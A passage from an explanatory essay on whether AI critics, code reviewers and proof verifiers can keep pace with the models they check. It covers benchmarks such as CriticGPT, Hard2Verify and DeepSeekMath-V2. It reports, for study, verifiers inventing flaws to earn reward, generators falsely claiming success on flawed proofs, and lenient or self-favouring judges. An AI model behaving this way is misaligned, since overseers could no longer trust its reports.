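Neither set contains natural errors that people had overlooked. Some evidence about such errors comes from answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem.

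People who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique and could change it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by removing false objections, which is the person's role in the C measure. Some false objections remained, since the teams still reported more imaginary bugs than people did alone.

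### Catching more bugs or inventing fewer

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and also an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a method they call Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The critic has to begin by quoting a passage of the code, and then comments on it. It does this four times.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the two best survive.
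3. The critic has to add another quoted passage to each survivor, again in four different ways. After three such rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.
4. The method selects the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

A larger m favours longer critiques. Changing m let the researchers vary the average number of quoted passages from two to five without retraining the critic. The main results use four. Teams of people and CriticGPT made fewer false claims at a given level of comprehensiveness than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

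McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. For code review in everyday use, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for OpenAI's later reviewer. It should make the comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At 10%, the average is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out.

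OpenAI chose to have its reviewer catch somewhat fewer bugs so that developers would trust its comments. This makes sense if developers would otherwise ignore the reviewer. But it also creates a CD gap, because the model leaves out suspected bugs that it could have described. Even an unlikely suspicion of a rare, disastrous flaw may be worth reporting, because catching the flaw would prevent so much harm.

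### Better critics on a fixed set of bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained critics from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Larger critics missed fewer planted bugs, and training for critique helped at every size. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match the trained critic.

These results don't show critics gaining on code writers, because the critics grew but the bugs stayed the same.

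The same limit applies to the rapid progress of 2026. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and people found the other half afterwards. A model reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and a panel of three models decided whether any of the model's comments described the known bug. The table averages the results for the two halves.

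| Reviewer | Bug named in the first comment | Bug named in the first five comments | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |

In the roughly five months between the first model and the last, the share of bugs named within five comments rose by 24 percentage points, but the share named in the first comment rose by only 6. Much of the progress therefore came with longer lists of comments. The benchmark doesn't count false comments, so it doesn't measure how much time readers would lose to them in the longer lists.

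Some of the improvement may reflect a greater tendency to report problems. The standard prompt encouraged models to mention only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 to be comprehensive, it wrote 4.7 comments per review and its score within five comments rose from 58% to 64%, closing about two fifths of the gap to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 could evidently explain some bugs that it had left out under the standard prompt. The same request made almost no difference for Opus 5.

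Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2% and named the bug in 56.2%. They had more trouble diagnosing the bug than finding where to look. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Someone who wanted to hide a bug could presumably mislead reviewers in the same way.

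Results were also worse on private code at a large company, by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. This difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the public projects and their later fixes in training, which can't be true of the private code.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best model would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They added the bugs people caught in the original reviews to the 64.2% of the remaining bugs that the model caught. No one worked with the model to produce this figure, and someone who had to read its comments, including the false ones, might do better or worse.

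Within a model family, size doesn't reliably predict how well a model reviews code either. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 samples and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed code better than the larger Sonnet 4.6.

### When the same model writes and reviews

Trębacz and colleagues come closer to measuring whether review keeps pace with writing, because OpenAI's coding system, Codex, uses the same underlying model for both. Its reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and it checks every proposed change at OpenAI. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

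OpenAI concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on model-written code. The figures support this only weakly because they measure how often developers act on a comment. They don't count the bugs the reviewer misses, so both percentages could stay the same even if Codex wrote subtler bugs that the reviewer never mentioned.

A second experiment tested the reviewer on bugs that people had confirmed, and varied the limit on how much it could reason. Even when it used a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But it found fewer in model-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster as the limit tightened. This fits the earlier finding that stronger writers' errors are harder to catch, although the two kinds of code may differ in other ways. Trębacz and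 colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the reviewer keeps a real advantage over the writer.

OpenAI found that access to the whole codebase helped GPT-5 catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), by contrast, all eight models did worse as they received more context. Those models got a fixed block of extra text, while OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed. *SWE-PRBench* also used human reviewers' comments as its ground truth, so a model would get no credit for finding a real bug that the reviewers had missed.

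### When the tests are wrong

Many measurements of D on code treat a program as correct if it passes its tests. OpenAI's audits of two widely used benchmarks show how unreliable this can be. Both benchmarks take their tasks from real software projects, and a model succeeds if its code changes pass hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of cases:

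- In 35.5%, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

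OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some of the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

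Faulty tests can create a trend in D where none exists. Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct programs but never pass a flawed one, and a perfect discriminator judges 100 programs from each of two writers.

| | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 60 | 90 |
| Flawed programs | 40 | 10 |
| Correct programs that fail the tests | 6 | 9 |
| Programs that the tests label as flawed | 46 | 19 |
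| Share of these that a perfect discriminator rejects | 40 / 46 = 87% | 10 / 19 = 53% |

The discriminator makes no mistakes, yet its measured true negative rate falls from 87% to 53% because more of the programs labeled as failures are actually correct. Tests that let flawed programs pass lower the measured true positive rate, because they make correct rejections look like false alarms.

A model can also score well because it has memorized information that a faulty test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized an option from the software's release notes. The tests required that option, but the task description didn't mention it. Such memorization raises G without better programming, and could raise D in the same way.

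Having models write more or better tests doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a model wrote tests to choose among up to 500 candidate programs. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one changed the accuracy of the choice by only 0.5 percentage points on one set of problems and 1.2 on another. The tests apparently still missed behaviour that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, also seem hard for models to write. In *VeriScale* (2026), the same models wrote both code and specifications, and stricter tests lowered the scores for specifications far more than those for code.

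### The gaps that researchers have measured on code

The evidence is best on the generator-discriminator (GD) gap. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on choosing between a program that passed its tests and one that failed, without running either. The benchmark also covers code repair and test writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing correctly 82% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

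Training models to reason at length mattered more than their size. Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 66%, 71% and 72%, while a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained specifically as a judge scored 56%. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some models' accuracy by up to 14%.

Three of the models also judged pairs of programs that they had written themselves.

| Writer of both programs | Correct choices, average of 12 judges | Correct choices by the writer itself |
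|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 73% |

All three did better than chance on their own code, so their GD gaps were positive. These percentages overstate the gaps, because each pair contains one right and one wrong program, and two random samples often don't. If all problems are equally hard, p is the writer's accuracy and a is its share of correct choices, the gap for N = 2 is

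D − G = 2p(1 − p)(a − ½)

Suppose a model writes two programs for each task and keeps the one it judges better. If it chooses correctly 73% of the time when only one program is correct, judging its own code would raise its success rate by 11.5 percentage points if half its programs are correct, and by about 4 points if 90% are.

We can't tell from the table whether stronger writers' bugs are harder to judge. For each writer, Jiang and colleagues could only use problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the stronger writers' pairs probably come from harder problems.

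The evidence on the CD gap is much thinner. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether a program contained a planted bug, and the discriminators improved smoothly with pretraining compute. But in the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that training a discriminator hadn't elicited all of the model's knowledge, and left studying the gap to future work. A critic that always looks for faults will also raise false objections to sound code, so the 54% doesn't establish that C was higher than D.

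Asking a model to explain its verdict can also change the verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o accepted almost no faulty programs on two benchmarks when it had to explain its judgement, but it also rejected more of the correct ones. A comparison of discriminator and critique performance would have to control for such changes in strictness.

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe the experiment closest to measuring the GC gap. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard competition problem, and couldn't run the code. This is nearly the C measure for two answers. Critiques from an early critic model the size of GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation, since it had only one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT needed a great many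 attempts to produce a correct solution. They don't report which solutions a discriminator would have chosen from the same pairs, so D and C can't be compared directly.

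## Checking mathematics, from final answers to proofs

An answer key checks mathematics much as tests check code, and the check is just as incomplete. It shows whether the final number is right, but not whether the reasoning is sound. For example, someone who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Many problems also have no final number to check, because the task is to prove something.

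### Matching answers, locating errors and judging proofs

Researchers use the word "verification" for tasks of very different difficulty.

| Task | What the verifier has to decide | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a final answer | Whether the last line is right | An answer key |
| Finding the first wrong step | Where the reasoning first fails | Experts' labels for each step |
| Judging a whole proof | Whether every step is correct and sufficiently justified | Experts' grades |

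Skill at judging final answers may not carry over to proofs. A verifier can judge a final answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results, as many did in *Variation in Verification*. A proof problem often states the conclusion already, which leaves no answer to compare. The verifier then has to follow an argument that may differ from its own and notice any cases the proof leaves out.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained by rewarding correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and, when used as verifiers, often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. Research-level proofs are even harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

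### Weak verifiers accept almost everything

*Hard2Verify* tests whether models can find errors in competition proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which cover 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Mathematical experts spent an average of 90 minutes per solution labeling all 1,860 steps, before three rounds of review. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error, lacks adequate justification or builds on an earlier wrong step.

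By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

The researchers then had 29 models label each step as correct or incorrect, without seeing the official solution. The table shows some of the results.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
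|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 93.1% | 57.3% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.0% | 37.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 91.9% | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% |

All of these models accept most correct steps. They differ in how many errors they catch, and the weakest approve nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning that the proof didn't cover the general case.

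Parameter count explains little of this. Balanced accuracy was nearly the same for the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and the 72-billion version of the older Qwen2.5 scored below the 14-billion one. The verifiers rank roughly by their ability to solve hard problems, which fits what *Variation in Verification* found on problems of medium difficulty.

Some of these verifiers had scored much higher on an older test, ProcessBench, in which the verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution. The solutions come from weaker writers, and most are to problems with a single final answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and the share of flawed ones in which it names exactly the first wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.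 Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and located the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify*.

The paper calls 37.3 well below random guessing, which it puts at 50. This comparison is too harsh, because it assumes that a random guesser would find the first wrong step half the time, when the solutions average about nine steps. The drop is still striking, although harder problems, stronger writers and stricter labels all contribute to it.

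### Rejecting a proof for the wrong step

The step labels also give a rough measure of the gap between verdicts and critiques. A verifier rejects a solution if it marks any step as wrong, but the rejection gives a person a useful place to start only if it points to a real flaw. *Hard2Verify* reports how often each model rejected flawed solutions and, from the same labels, how well it located the first wrong step. The counts below follow from those rates.

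| Verifier | Flawed solutions rejected, out of 158 | First wrong step located | Share of rejections that locate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 57% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 122 | 67 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 41% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 79 | 30 | 38% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 89 | 32 | 36% |
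| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91 | 27 | 30% |

Even GPT-5 rejected 41 flawed solutions without identifying the first error, either blaming a step the experts considered sound or objecting only to a later error. The smallest Qwen3 model did this in 70% of its correct rejections. The larger Qwen3 models rejected slightly fewer flawed solutions but located slightly more errors, so the smaller model's lead in rejections was probably luck.

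This isn't a true CD gap, because a verifier can point to the right step but misdescribe its error, and an objection to a later step may be valid and useful. But the pattern resembles that in Thorat and colleagues' data on summaries, where large models also gave better reasons for their correct rejections.

### The accept-everything floor

*Hard2Verify* also offers evidence that verifying a solution is easier than writing one. The researchers compared the share of steps that each of the three solution-writing models got right (the solve rate) with the share it labeled correctly when checking its own solution (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on nearly all problems, so the paper concludes, with some optimism, that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

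The comparison can't support this. Consider a verifier that labels every step "correct" without reading it. On a solution with 58% correct steps it gets exactly 58% of the labels right, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. Equality is the floor for this measure, and reaching it takes no skill. The difference between the two rates is

verification rate − solve rate = (wrong steps rejected − correct steps rejected) / all steps

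A verifier therefore comes out ahead as soon as it catches more errors than it raises false alarms. GPT-4.1, which catches only 14% of wrong steps, manages this easily across the whole dataset. It rejects about 110 wrong steps and 19 correct ones, so it labels 63% of the steps correctly, 5 points above the floor. (GPT-4.1 wrote none of the solutions, but the arithmetic is the same.)

An early mistake also affects the two rates differently. Steps that build on an error count as wrong, so one mistake may make ten of the writer's later steps wrong, while a verifier that notices it can label all ten correctly.

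The results still support some of the optimism. GPT-5 rejects about 614 wrong steps and only 61 correct ones, which puts it nearly 30 points above the floor. When judging whole solutions, it accepts 36 of the 42 correct ones and 10 of the 158 flawed ones. Keeping only the solutions it accepts would raise the share that is fully correct from 21% to 78%, compared with just 25% for GPT-4.1. These gains pool all problems and all three writers, so a verifier gets some credit for recognising hard problems and weak writers. Still, GPT-5 can clearly tell many good proofs from bad ones at a level close to its own.

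How well the models judged their own work is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, which could mean it favours its own work. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. However, GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, labelled nearly everything "correct" and failed to identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. This counts against the hope that verifiers can be much weaker than the models they check.

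### Training a verifier to give real reasons

The work on DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks proofs, comes much closer to the CD gap. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution. It lists any flaws and then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematical experts scored the training proofs. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward for a properly formatted response was

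1 − |s′ − s|

This formula doesn't depend on the flaws the verifier lists. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a zero but invents a flaw to justify the score, like the critic in the earlier razor problem, gets the full reward.

The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

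(1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The verifier now earned little credit for a correct score backed by an invented reason. On held-out proofs, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate.

C therefore appears to have risen while D stayed the same. This suggests that the verifier could already give better reasons than those its first round of training rewarded, which is encouraging for oversight because developers can change what they reward.

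However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings of 0.85 and 0.96, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Ratings by experts who had no part in the training would be more convincing. The meta-verifier's ratings also cover only the flaws that an analysis reports, so an analysis can score well while leaving out others.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a generator. They had noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to claim success, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Their remedy was to reward both parts:

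0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on whether the generator predicts the verifier's score and gives valid reasons. A generator that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if it rates the proof perfect, and 0.24 if it accurately assesses the flaws. The full reward of 1 requires a correct proof and an accurate assessment, so the best strategy is to find and repair flaws before finishing.

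For each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, the researchers ran 32 attempts and let the model choose the proof it had scored highest. The chosen proofs were much better than the average attempt, which is a positive GD gap, although DeepSeek's own verifier measured the quality. Experts did grade the competition results, in which the model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified genuine flaws in its attempt.

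The project also had to deal with the question of keeping pace. As the generator improved, the verifier began to miss flaws on a single reading, and expert labeling became slower. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
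3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

The procedure relies on checking a reported flaw being easier than finding one, as does the use of critiques to help people. Repeated reading also helps. If each independent reading has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 readings will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, the procedure labels such proofs as correct and trains the next verifier to accept them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but this agreement is reassuring only about flaws that the experts would catch.

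### Proof graders in 2026

A verifier that rejects everything can look good for the same reason as one that accepts everything. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three cheaper models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only about 30% of the proofs in its data deserve a pass, so a judge that fails every proof already agrees with human graders 71.5% of the time. The paper therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

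κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each passed proofs at random, at their usual rate. Suppose a judge passes 28.5% of proofs, as the humans do, and agrees with them on 85%. Chance agreement is then 0.715² + 0.285² ≈ 0.59, and κ is about 0.63. For the judge that fails everything, observed and chance agreement are both 71.5%, so κ is zero.

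On university-level proofs, *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges gave inflated grades compared with experts, who gave full credit for any sound proof, however unusual the method. Judges favoured solutions by models from their own family by at most 0.033 (for Gemini), which is small compared with the inflation. Replacing a judge with one from another company would therefore probably not remove the leniency.

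As in best-of-N selection, a grader's leniency matters less when only the ranking counts. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to write proofs, using a grader's scores as the training signal. The method compares several proofs of the same problem, so a grader that adds a point to every proof does no harm.

To choose between graders, the researchers used 438 solutions that people had graded and a second set in which Gemini 3 Pro's grades served as the ground truth. The graders differed very little on the second set, so they agree with Gemini 3 Pro about equally well, but the comparison can't reveal errors they share with that model.

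Graders of competition proofs also work from a reference solution, which overseers of new mathematics wouldn't have. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts used the official marking scheme and a reference solution to grade 48 solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, working independently before agreeing on a single grade for each. The model judges in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* also read a correct solution before grading. These grades are evidence about D only, since a 1 out of 7 doesn't identify the flaw.

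### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can avoid unreliable judges by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check requires no understanding of the subject, and persuasive text can't hide a gap in the proof.

Lean rejects practically 100% of invalid formal proofs. It can accept an informal proof only if someone can translate it into a formal one. A failed translation doesn't show that the proof is wrong, and the error message may be about the translation rather than the mathematics.

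The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so a person has to. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, but the formal version allows any pair that differs by at most 2, including a prime paired with itself. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would then be enough, and Lean would accept it.

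This still leaves people with much less to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that came with a list of its main formal results. Someone checking the translation had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. They also had to check the definitions those statements use, but not the arguments.

A formal proof can also be right while the written proof that accompanies it is wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a formal version in Lean. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the Lean code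 with the written proof and found that they don't match. For example, one estimate is stronger in the written proof than in the code, so the Lean check doesn't establish that the written proof is correct.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led this work, thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the verdict "solved" is right, but the explanation that people can read remains unchecked. The critique benchmarks showed the same combination of a sound verdict and a doubtful reason, though here a proof checker gives the verdict.

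### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors.

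The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs and corrected claims to an updated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the sign error to an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

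The withdrawn and revised manuscripts together make up 2.4% of the release. This figure counts only problems found by then, and most of the manuscripts had had no expert reader, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

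Reading the manuscripts is slow work even for specialists. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In an article republished as Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply labelled at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. The reply, as she quotes it, doesn't include a specific flaw that a mathematician could check.

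The release shows that a model can outpace its human checkers through the volume of its proofs, even if its errors are no subtler. Three hours of computation per result produced more proofs than the relevant experts could read in weeks. Lean removes much of that burden for the formalised part, but people, or verifiers like those *Hard2Verify* tested, must check the rest. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, argued that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

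For its next results, on October 26, OpenAI brought in outside experts from the start. One was a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the 2022 experiments, has no algorithm much faster than exhaustive search. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version, and that three complexity theorists will still lead a review. Two of them helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. For a claimed result in quantum physics, a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until they are convinced it is correct.

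## Reasoning time and training for verification

DeepSeek's verifier gave better reasons after a change in its reward, with no increase in model size, so size alone doesn't determine the gaps. Developers can get better judgements from the same model by letting it reason for longer, combining several of its judgements, or training it to verify. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported gains from generative verifiers, which write out a check before giving a verdict.

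### Verifiers that write and verifiers that only score

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, describe how a generative verifier chooses between solutions:

1. The verifier receives the problem and one complete solution.
2. It writes a check that goes through the solution step by step.
3. It ends with a verdict, "Yes" if the answer is correct and "No" if it isn't.
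4. The solution's score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" after writing the check.
5. The verifier repeats this several times, and its checks differ because of randomness in the word choice. The final score is the average. Counting the "Yes" verdicts also works well.
6. The solution with the highest average score wins.

A scoring model skips the writing. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, made one from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. In training, they compared right solutions with wrong ones and minimized

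−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the right solution, r₂ is the score of the wrong one, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The penalty is small when the right solution scores much higher.

Generative verifiers take far longer to run than scoring models. A 32-billion-parameter model took about 24 minutes on one graphics processor to write 32 solutions to a competition problem. The scoring model judged all 32 in 1.66 seconds, while a generative verifier that checked each solution twice took 57 minutes.

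A written check also gives a person something to read, but it may not be a good critique. Singhi and colleagues trained their verifier on checks written by GPT-4o, which could see a reference solution, and kept only the checks with the right verdict. A check that rejected a bad solution by blaming a sound step would have passed this filter. CriticGPT, by contrast, learned from people's rankings of the critiques themselves. The trained verifier needed much less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy, so training raised D, but it is unknown whether it also raised C.

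Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements makes a verifier's verdict steadier, but this helps only if the verifier is usually right. With five independent judgements, a verifier that catches a certain flaw 60% of the time would catch it 68% of the time by majority vote, while one that catches it only 40% of the time would drop to 32%.

### What reasoning models do when they check themselves

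Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight such models and used a language model to find every point where an answer appeared in the reasoning. More than 90% of the passages after an answer ended by confirming it, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer into a right one.

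The 2% figure understates how well self-checking works, because most of these passages follow an answer that is already right. Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers gives a fairer estimate. The last column below divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected, net |
|---|---|---|---|
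| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

"Net" corrections are the wrong answers a model corrected minus the right answers it abandoned. Across all eight models, they range from 7% to 19% of wrong first answers. Final accuracy was lower than first accuracy in only 3 of the 40 combinations of model and test, so models seldom abandoned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

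These figures exclude corrections a model makes before its first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85–95% of rechecks of earlier steps confirmed those steps. Confirming a correct step is the right verdict, so this is evidence of wasted computation more than of poor judgement.

On less routine problems, models may more often find the right answer but fail to give it. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) gave Japanese riddles to four reasoning models and, whenever the final answer was wrong, searched the model's reasoning for the correct solution. The solution appeared in the reasoning for 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview's wrong answers and 39% of Grok 4's. These figures are upper limits on how often a model rejected an answer it had judged correct, because the search also counts words that the model listed in passing.

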